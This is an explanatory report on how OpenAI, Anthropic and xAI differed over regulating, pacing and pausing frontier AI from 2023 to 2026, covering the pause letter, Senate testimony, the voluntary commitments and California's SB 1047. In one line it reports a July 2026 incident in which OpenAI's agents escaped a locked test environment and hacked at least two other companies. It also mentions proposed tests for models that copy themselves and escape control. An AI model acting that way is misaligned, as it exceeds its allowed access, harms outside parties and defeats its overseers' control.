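# How Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have differed on regulating and slowing frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

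## The three companies and the rules at issue

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are American companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Between 2023 and 2026 the heads of all three said that governments should regulate this work, and each at some point called for slowing it. They differed over how strict the rules should be, whether the federal government or the states should write them, and how much a company should do before the law requires it. The disagreements are partly personal. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, helped found OpenAI and later sued it, and most of Anthropic's founders once worked at OpenAI.

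### Founders, owners and models

Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and Musk left the board in 2018. He has since tried to buy the company and has sued it for putting profit first. Axios' *AI leaders versus Elon Musk* points out that Musk set up xAI as a for-profit business himself. A judge dismissed the suit in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had filed too late, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

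OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 and in October 2025 turned it into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the corporation when the change took effect and Microsoft held roughly 27%, with the rest held by employees, former employees and investors. Under that arrangement, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board, which weakens the Foundation's control as an outside check. Altman is chief executive. The company's strongest public model in December 2026 was GPT-6.2 Astra.

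OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in September, citing the work that safety would require. The company had given another reason in June, when it said that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) adds that OpenAI cut its fundraising target after investors showed less interest than it had expected.

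Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others started Anthropic in 2021, most of them after leaving OpenAI over its direction. It too is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual division of control. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. The founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

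Anthropic priced its shares at $83 for its Nasdaq debut on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The sale closed a day later with 1.127 billion shares sold (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion at that price. The new shareholders cannot outvote the founders on how fast to develop AI, but they can press the company through its share price and its need for capital: Mowshowitz put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's models are called Claude, and the strongest public one in December 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2.

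Musk announced xAI in July 2023, a few months after he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. It merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). SpaceX had gone public on 12 June in a record $75 billion share sale, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026), so people who invest in xAI also invest in rockets and satellites. xAI's models are the Grok series, then in its fourth generation, which Musk promotes as speaking with fewer filters than its rivals.

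### What each said at the start about racing

OpenAI made the most specific early promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions.

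The promise was weaker than it looks, because OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to success, and it left the terms to case-by-case agreements. The Charter also states that OpenAI must stay at the cutting edge, since advocacy alone would not be enough. The clause therefore restrained OpenAI only once a rival was close to success, and the rest of the Charter gave the company reason to compete until then.

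In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the charter's clause on assisting a rival instead of racing it, along with a cap on investors' returns, as evidence that the company's incentives were sound. The 2025 reorganisation removed the cap and gave every holder ordinary stock. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, noticed that the clause is missing from the newer statement of principles, Altman's *Our principles* (2026). Altman promised there to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain this omission. He wrote that he expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before it goes further. That is arguably a broader commitment, since it does not depend on a rival being ahead. But it doesn't specify what would trigger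 such a period, so nobody can say when OpenAI has broken it.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic said it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic held that the worst dangers might appear only in models near human level, so safety researchers need such models to study, but it acknowledged that building them risks hastening those dangers.

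In a forum thread about the essay *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front of the pack but not lead it. This is hearsay, and no company document cited here contains such a pledge. By November 2026 Amodei was defending a different position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that a safety-minded company pulls its rivals toward better practice more strongly when it leads, but he conceded that being ahead also accelerates the field.

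Musk started xAI out of concern about who else would control the technology. He had called AI a "fundamental risk" to civilisation in 2017 and asked for regulation. In a CNBC interview two months before xAI's launch, he complained that Microsoft might have more power over OpenAI than its leaders realised, that Google's Larry Page was "cavalier" about the technology, and that companies should not be profiting from it. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'*, reported these remarks and found little on xAI's new website beyond a list of people and a goal, to "understand the true nature of the universe". The list included an adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. On the evidence of that launch, xAI had not stated any condition under which it would slow down.

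### From publishing a policy to stopping

The rules that the companies have argued over since 2023 can be roughly ranked by how much they demand. The least demanding requires a company to publish its safety framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company still writes the policy. The next requires the company to tell an authority about incidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. A stricter rule requires outside testing, in which assessors who do not answer to the company examine its models. Amodei favours a thorough version of this, in which an outside assessor, called an embedded evaluator, works inside the company with access like an employee's.

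Under the measures described so far, the company makes the final decision about its models. If an assessor reports that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the company can still release it and take the criticism. Blocking power gives a government legal authority to stop a model from being trained, released or used. Pacing goes further by slowing the development of stronger models in general, even if no one has found a fault in a particular model. A law might set a minimum interval between one model and the next, or limit recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI models do the research that produces stronger AI models. The strictest measure is a pause, which stops the training or release of stronger models for a set time or until developers meet some condition.

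The order is not strict, since a blocking power that no official ever uses burdens a company less than a test that takes six months. Support for one measure is also weak evidence of support for the next. For example, Amodei's outline for a law runs from risk assessments to pacing, but he rejects a pause.

Every one of these rules needs a way to decide which models it covers, and lawmakers have mostly reached for a compute threshold. This is an amount of training computation, in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which a rule applies. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations for each parameter, or adjustable number in the model, and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Take an invented model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens:

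6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover it. With 35 trillion tokens, the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, and the rule applies. Such a threshold is attractive because a company can do this calculation before training starts, and small developers fall well below it. Its weakness is that computation is only one of the three ingredients Anthropic named in 2023, along with data and better algorithms. When algorithms improve, a model can acquire the same dangerous ability with less computation and fall below a threshold that would once have covered it.

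Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, is a separate dispute that can arise with any of these rules. Suppose a state gives companies 15 days to report an incident and Congress then passes a law that allows 30. If the federal law is a floor, states can set stricter rules and the 15-day deadline still applies, but if it is a ceiling, companies have 30 days. A company can therefore support a federal law whose preemption clause leaves it with fewer duties than before.

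### Why no company says it will slow down alone

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down by itself. Altman told reporters that week that pacing was in everyone's interest, and had written in April that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone.

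Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In Mowshowitz's reading of the share prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research, and that, apart from embedding evaluators, it would slow down only if the whole industry did.

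Musk has made the argument more through his actions than his words. In 2017 he warned that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. In 2023 he asked for a pause, did not get one, and entered the race. This suggests he thought staying out would leave AI development to people he trusted less.

The argument that companies have no choice but to race is sound under certain assumptions, though companies that profit from racing have an obvious motive to make it. An example with invented numbers shows which assumptions it needs. Companies A and B each decide whether to race or hold back in a market worth 10. If both move at the same speed, they get 5 each. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Racing also raises the odds of a disaster that would hurt both, so each company that races subtracts 3 from both companies' payoffs.

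| Payoff to A, then to B | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by holding back and 6 by racing. If B races, A gets −2 by holding back and −1 by racing. Racing is better by 1 in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get −1, though each would prefer the 5 they would get if both held back. By racing, A gains 4 in sales and bears 3 in extra danger, while B loses 4 in sales and also bears 3 in extra danger. In these terms, OpenAI's Charter clause was a promise to take −2 when −1 was available, unless the rival it assisted shared its gains.

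Verification by itself does not change this. If A knows for certain that B is racing, A's best reply is still to race. Verification matters when detection has consequences. If inspectors catch a racer with probability *p* and the fine is *F*, racing is no longer the better choice when *p* × *F* exceeds 1. A fine of 4 therefore works if inspectors catch more than one violation in four, but if they catch only one in twenty, the fine has to exceed 20. A government with blocking power can prevent racing altogether, and each company then gets its payoff of 5.

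The companies might also police each other, if they meet again and again. Let each hold back until it sees the other race, and race for good after that. Let each value the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one. A company that cheats in secret for *k* rounds gets 6 in each of them and −1 in every round afterwards, so honesty pays as long as

5 ≥ 6(1 − *d*ᵏ) − *d*ᵏ, which simplifies to *d*ᵏ ≥ 1/7.

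At *d* = 0.8, the bargain survives eight rounds of undetected cheating and collapses at nine. Embedded evaluators shorten the time a cheat can hide, which is an argument for using them even where there is no fine, provided that rivals learn what they find. The argument fails if a single lead can decide the contest permanently, as people fear could happen with recursive self-improvement, because rivals would have no later round in which to retaliate.

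The result of the example is most sensitive to the figure for danger. If it rises from 3 to anything above 4, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. "We cannot slow down alone" is therefore partly a claim about how dangerous one's own work is. Amodei accepts this, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Short pauses also happen. Altman said that the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

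Amodei would also dispute the payoff for holding back. He says that responsible practices attract recruits and customers, and that rivals then copy them. If these effects were worth more than 1 in the example, holding back would be worthwhile on its own. His evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting, which is weak support for a claim about training speed, because slowing training requires a much larger sacrifice than most safety practices do.

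There are also more than two real laboratories, and they choose among many speeds. A law that binds three American companies does not bind Chinese developers, which is why proposals for pacing so often come with proposals for an agreement with Beijing. The table also omits the public, which would suffer most of the harm from a disaster and so might want far more restraint than the two companies would agree on. The public might also lose from their agreement if the terms kept new competitors out. Critics call that regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

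## 2023: the pause letter, calls for licensing and the first promises

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most advanced model, in March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI lab to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

### The letter and its signatories

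The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all the key developers. If the labs did not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. For the longer term, the letter called for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm.

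The signatories also cited *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published a month earlier, in which OpenAI had written that leading developers might at some point need independent review before training, and might need to limit the growth of the computation they used. The signatories replied, "That point is now."

The letter was far too vague to work as a rule. It contained no compute threshold or test for what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", so a lab could have trained a large new model and argued that it was no stronger. It also contained no method of verification and no condition for ending the pause beyond the six-month minimum.

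The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and later passed 31,000. The Future of Life Institute published a sample of just over 100 prominent signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Musk. The sample also included the heads of a few smaller AI companies, such as Stability AI and Conjecture, and three researchers at Google's DeepMind. Nobody in the sample was from OpenAI or Anthropic.

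Musk signed the letter as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. He was setting up xAI in the same months, and in June 2023 he said that he had not expected agreement on a pause. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have done xAI little harm, because it had no model to hold back and could have spent the six months catching up. Musk may have been sincere, since he had been asking for regulation since 2017, but his signature is weak evidence of how xAI would have behaved under a pause.

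### Altman's objection

Altman answered the letter on 16 May in testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. OpenAI's stated plans were already close to what the letter asked for. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman said that the company had waited more than six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it, was not training GPT-5, and had no plans to start in the next six months.

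He rejected the letter's reasoning. He thought that audits and safety standards mattered and that a "calendar-clock pause" did not. He asked what everyone would do after stopping for six months, and whether they would then stop for another six. The signatories had partly answered this by asking the labs to spend the time on shared protocols, but they had not said what should happen if the protocols weren't ready in time.

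Figures from Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, help to show what six months was worth. He told the same subcommittee in July that the power of an AI system depends roughly on three things multiplied together. The number of chips used in training was growing two- to fivefold a year, the speed of chips was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year:

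- low estimate: 2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 5.7 times a year
- high estimate: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year

Over half a year, that is a factor of 2.4 to 4.5. A pause in training would mostly have delayed this growth, because companies could have kept buying chips and improving algorithms, then trained a much larger model when the pause ended. So the value of the pause depended heavily on the protocols, which is roughly Altman's point.

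His alternative also had a gap, because it left OpenAI to decide when it had found something it did not understand and had to pause. He expected this to happen sometimes, but in May 2023 he saw no reason to hold off training the next model.

Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, had signed the letter. When Senator Josh Hawley pressed him on it, Marcus said he took it "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to hold back the release of products to, say, 100 million people without outside review. This position is closer to Altman's tests than to the letter's text.

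### A licence for the strongest models

Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves and escape the developer's control, and independent experts would check the results. These rules would have allowed the government to block a model's release. Senator Dick Durbin remarked that he could not recall large companies coming to the committee to plead for regulation.

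Altman's proposal was narrower than it sounded. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do at the time, so GPT-4 would presumably not have needed one. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". Registration would tell officials who is building what, while licensing would let them refuse permission.

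Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line for licensing should fall. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though it might have to come down as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating what people believe. That would track the danger better, but a model's abilities, unlike the compute used to train it, often become clear only after training. Under Altman's proposal, developers would need a licence for training as well as for release, so they would have to predict a model's abilities before they started, a difficulty he did not address.

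Marcus and Hawley also raised the risk of regulatory capture at the hearing. Marcus warned of rules that keep out small competitors and achieve nothing else. Hawley said that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that are supposed to watch them, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI.

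Altman responded that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that start-ups and open-source developers should have room to work. This addresses the worry about small firms, but it does less for a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, because that company would need a licence as soon as it came close. At the senators' request, Altman also offered to send them a list of suitable tests and the names of people qualified to run the agency. None of this proves a bad motive, but the leading company would have helped design the tests its rivals had to pass to get a licence.

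### OpenAI's plan for superintelligence

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further in an OpenAI post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), about future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

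They proposed that the leading developers coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much frontier models' abilities grow each year. Altman endorsed the second option, pacing, again in 2026. They also expected that the world would eventually need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. This new agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their release. Companies could adopt such measures voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow.

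Nobody could have used the post to hold OpenAI to a slower schedule in 2023, because it gives no figure for the yearly limit, no way of measuring it and no date. It also excludes the products OpenAI was then selling, whose risks the three men compared to those of other internet technologies.

They rejected an outright stop, arguing that the benefits were too large, the costs were falling and the number of developers was growing. Stopping would therefore take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. This is a serious argument, but it also applies to their own proposal for a yearly limit, which would fail if someone secretly ignored it. The post suggests tracking computing power and energy use to catch such projects. If that tracking is good enough to enforce a limit, it would also do much to enforce a stop. The remaining argument for a limit over a stop is that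 developers have less reason to cheat if they can still make progress.

### Amodei's tests

Amodei spent much of his 25 July testimony on biological weapons. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity specialists for six months and found that existing models could fill in some of the difficult steps in causing biological harm, though "incompletely and unreliably". He projected a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years. He gave the findings only in outline, so the public could not check them, although he said the company had briefed government officials.

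He asked Congress to tighten control of the supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the security of finished models, and to fund improvements in the science of testing. His main request was a "testing and auditing regime". Developers would test models at regular checkpoints during training and again before release, and a model that failed could not be sold.

He and Altman agreed on that last point but differed over who should be in charge. Amodei suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement body, should oversee the tests, and he did not ask for licences or a new agency. His written testimony doesn't explain who would punish a company that released a model that failed the tests, whereas the agency Altman proposed could revoke the company's licence. But Amodei suggested that a law could require the tests for all models, while Altman wanted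 to exempt the less capable ones.

Amodei also wrote more frankly that, because AI systems were so hard to control, strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped that companies would instead compete to be the first to meet the standards. One of the dangers of regulation that Altman listed was that it might slow American companies and let China move ahead. Amodei shared the worry about adversaries, but thought that control of the chip supply would give the United States enough of a lead to adopt strict rules at home.

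### The White House commitments

Four days before Amodei testified, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists three rounds of signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023, eight more companies that September, and Apple in July 2024. xAI was not among them. Musk had only just announced the company when the first group signed, and the White House may not have invited it, but it was a year old by the time Apple joined.

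The companies made eight promises:

- to have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, which is known as red-teaming
- to share information about risks with each other and with governments
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images
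- to publish reports on what their models can do and where they fail
- to do research on risks to society
- to support work on major social problems, such as climate change and disease

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. It set no standard that models had to meet before release and included no penalties or monitoring system. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July hearing, welcomed the promises but called them "unspecific and unenforceable" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). At the hearing, Amodei suggested that Congress make the testing promise law.

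Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether the companies had kept their eight commitments. They divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

| Company | Signed | Indicators met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
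| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% each |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% each |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% each |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |
| xAI | did not sign | not scored |

OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator, 25 to 24. The two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of all scores, so that gap is too small to be meaningful. Anthropic also received full marks on the four indicators for marking AI-generated sound and images, although Claude produced neither. Without those four, Anthropic met 20 of 26 indicators, or 77%.

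The two companies did stand out on some of the more demanding items. They were the only ones to red-team for every kind of risk named in the commitments, and the only ones with agreements giving the government's AI Safety Institute access to their models. Both did less well on protecting model weights, meeting two of three indicators, though no company did better and eleven met none. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the 17% fits the individual scores.

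These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that protected its models well but didn't disclose it would score zero, and the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even where the company's other behaviour worked against it. The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the promises. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, for instance, which they might have done anyway as advertising. *MIT Technology Review* had asked the first seven signatories about their progress after one year, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on sharing information and public reporting.

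### The distance between the companies at the end of 2023

At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic held similar positions. Their chief executives both wanted the law to keep dangerous models off the market, and disagreed mainly about which agency should enforce this and how much delay was acceptable. Anthropic had also published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework, in September. Musk had called for a stricter measure than either executive, but xAI had not joined the voluntary commitments.

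Altman and Amodei could agree easily at this stage because neither had yet had to accept someone else's terms. Congress had not passed a law setting the threshold, the tests or the penalties.

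## 2024: three positions on California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed an amended version in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Anthropic asked for changes and then cautiously favoured the bill, OpenAI opposed it, and Musk supported it.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for rented computing power. The bill also applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have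 changed only with inflation.

That fixed cost condition would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching the threshold then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours, or about $139 million.

If the rent falls to $1.40, the same training run costs about $97 million and the bill no longer applies, although the model is just as dangerous.

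Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a "safety and security protocol". The protocol was a safety framework that had to include the tests the developer would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish it, with redactions allowed to protect trade secrets and public safety. The shutdown requirement covered training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies other people had downloaded, so it would have done little about a model whose weights were already public.

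The next duties applied before the developer released the model or used it internally for anything beyond training and testing. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes a model committed with little human oversight. The developer could not release or use a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm.

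This was weaker than the licence Altman had proposed in 2023, because the developer would have made the first judgement and needed nobody's permission. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), which supported the bill, called it "the bare minimum" for effective regulation. But the state Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, so California would have had limited blocking power.

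The bill would also have required each developer, from January 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had complied with the bill, rather than independently testing the model. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, and could not have punished employees who took concerns to the state.

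If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one, which is small compared with the harms the bill described. The Attorney General could also sue for damages, including punitive damages, which could have been far larger. In deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers.

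### What the August amendments removed

Wiener had accepted substantial changes to reach this version. The most important was to civil penalties, which the state could have sought under the earlier text from a developer whose precautions fell short, even if nothing had gone wrong. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the amendments limited these penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so he had a reason to present the changes as modest.

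The amendments also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office to oversee developers and issue safety guidance. Its main remaining duties went to an existing agency, under a nine-member board. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause them. Wiener also removed perjury charges for false compliance statements and a requirement for uniform prices for computing power and AI models.

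Some changes made the bill stricter. It now required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, not just send them to the state. The rules for auditors became binding. The final text set the first audits for 2026, while an earlier California State Assembly committee analysis had put them in 2028.

### Anthropic's two letters

In a letter to an Assembly committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised support if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic had proposed, and said it "may or may not" support a bill that contained only some of them.

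Anthropic wanted the bill to rely on deterrence instead of enforcement before harm occurred. Companies would have to publish a safety plan and tell the truth about it, but the state would not decide what went into it. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best precautions, so officials might lock the industry into bad ones. Its executives had spent months writing its Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

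The final bill contained some of what Anthropic had asked for:

| Anthropic's request in July | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, though other bodies took over some duties |
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or false plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Narrower penalties, but injunctions still possible for other violations |
| Let companies decide what their plans contain | The bill still listed required contents |
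| Consider the quality of a plan when judging reasonable care | Added |
| Drop uniform pricing | Dropped |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept at 72 hours |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Kept, with lighter duties |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept |

Deterrence has a serious weakness when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected harm to the public is $2 billion, but the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million. It would therefore reject a $500 million precaution that removed the whole risk. Anthropic's exception for imminent catastrophic risks would help only if officials saw the danger in time, and they would be less likely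 to see it without audits or required tests.

The letter is also hard to reconcile with the compulsory tests Amodei had asked the Senate for in July 2023. By July 2024, Anthropic wanted companies to choose their own tests, even though the science of testing, while still immature, had advanced since then.

Amodei wrote the second letter himself and sent it to Newsom on 21 August. Anthropic (2024) now judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although the company was "not certain of this". It considered the amended bill about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. The main benefits it saw were honesty about safety plans and a clearer legal standard of care. Its remaining worries included the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and the chance that auditors would interpret their duties too broadly.

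In the letter, Amodei never plainly asked Newsom to sign the bill, but he did answer the argument that California should wait for the federal government to act. Although he thought these risks might in theory be a federal responsibility, he doubted that Congress would act in time. He thought it was too early to write detailed rules, which he expected might make sense in as little as two or three years. But he also expected that serious misuse might become possible within one to three years, and so possibly before those rules were written.

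### OpenAI's case for federal rules

On the same day, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, while state agencies would compete for the same few specialists. It also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their contest with China, and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon would leave matters such as deepfakes, bias in hiring and data centre construction to the states.

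Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, although Kwon did object to the Attorney General and a state board enforcing safety protocols, because they were state bodies. He did not argue that the tests were unworkable or the penalties too high, so it is hard to tell from the letter whether OpenAI would have accepted the same bill from Congress.

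The federal measures he offered as alternatives were much weaker. He endorsed three bills in Congress, which would give legal backing to the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing, and fund AI education. As he described them, none would require OpenAI to test a model or hold one back. He also cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which the next president could easily undo. Preferring federal law is reasonable, since a model released in one state is available in all of them, but in August 2024 it meant choosing no binding law over SB 1047. Altman had asked the Senate for licensing only 15 months earlier.

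The threat that companies would leave California was also weak. Wiener answered that the bill would apply to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it was headquartered (Fortune, 2024). To avoid the bill, a company would have had to give up the California market.

Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two researchers who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, wrote in a public letter to California's leaders that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was actually proposed. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, signed an open letter supporting the bill. They considered it feasible for their companies to test the strongest models for severe harms and to build safeguards. They knew the work, so their view counts against the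 claim that the bill demanded the impossible. But they were a self-selected group, so their letter is not evidence of what most of their colleagues thought.

### Musk's support and its price

Musk posted his endorsement on 26 August, two days before the Assembly voted. He wrote that it was "a tough call" and that California "should probably pass" the bill. Hetzner (2024) noted in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* that the law would probably affect Musk too, because xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis.

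SB 1047 would have burdened xAI if Newsom had signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety frameworks they could adapt, but xAI had yet to publish one. It would have needed a protocol, an auditor and a way of reporting incidents, and these requirements are harder on a company that is trying to catch up. Musk's endorsement of the bill is therefore better evidence of sincerity than his signature on the pause letter.

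Because the bill was vetoed, xAI never had to comply with it. Nothing in the public record of the bill shows that xAI lost a customer or an investor, or was delayed by even a day, because of Musk's endorsement, and he risked little beyond annoying people who disagreed. The law would also have bound OpenAI, which he was suing. After the veto, xAI could still have adopted the bill's requirements voluntarily, which would have tested his support more directly.

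### The veto

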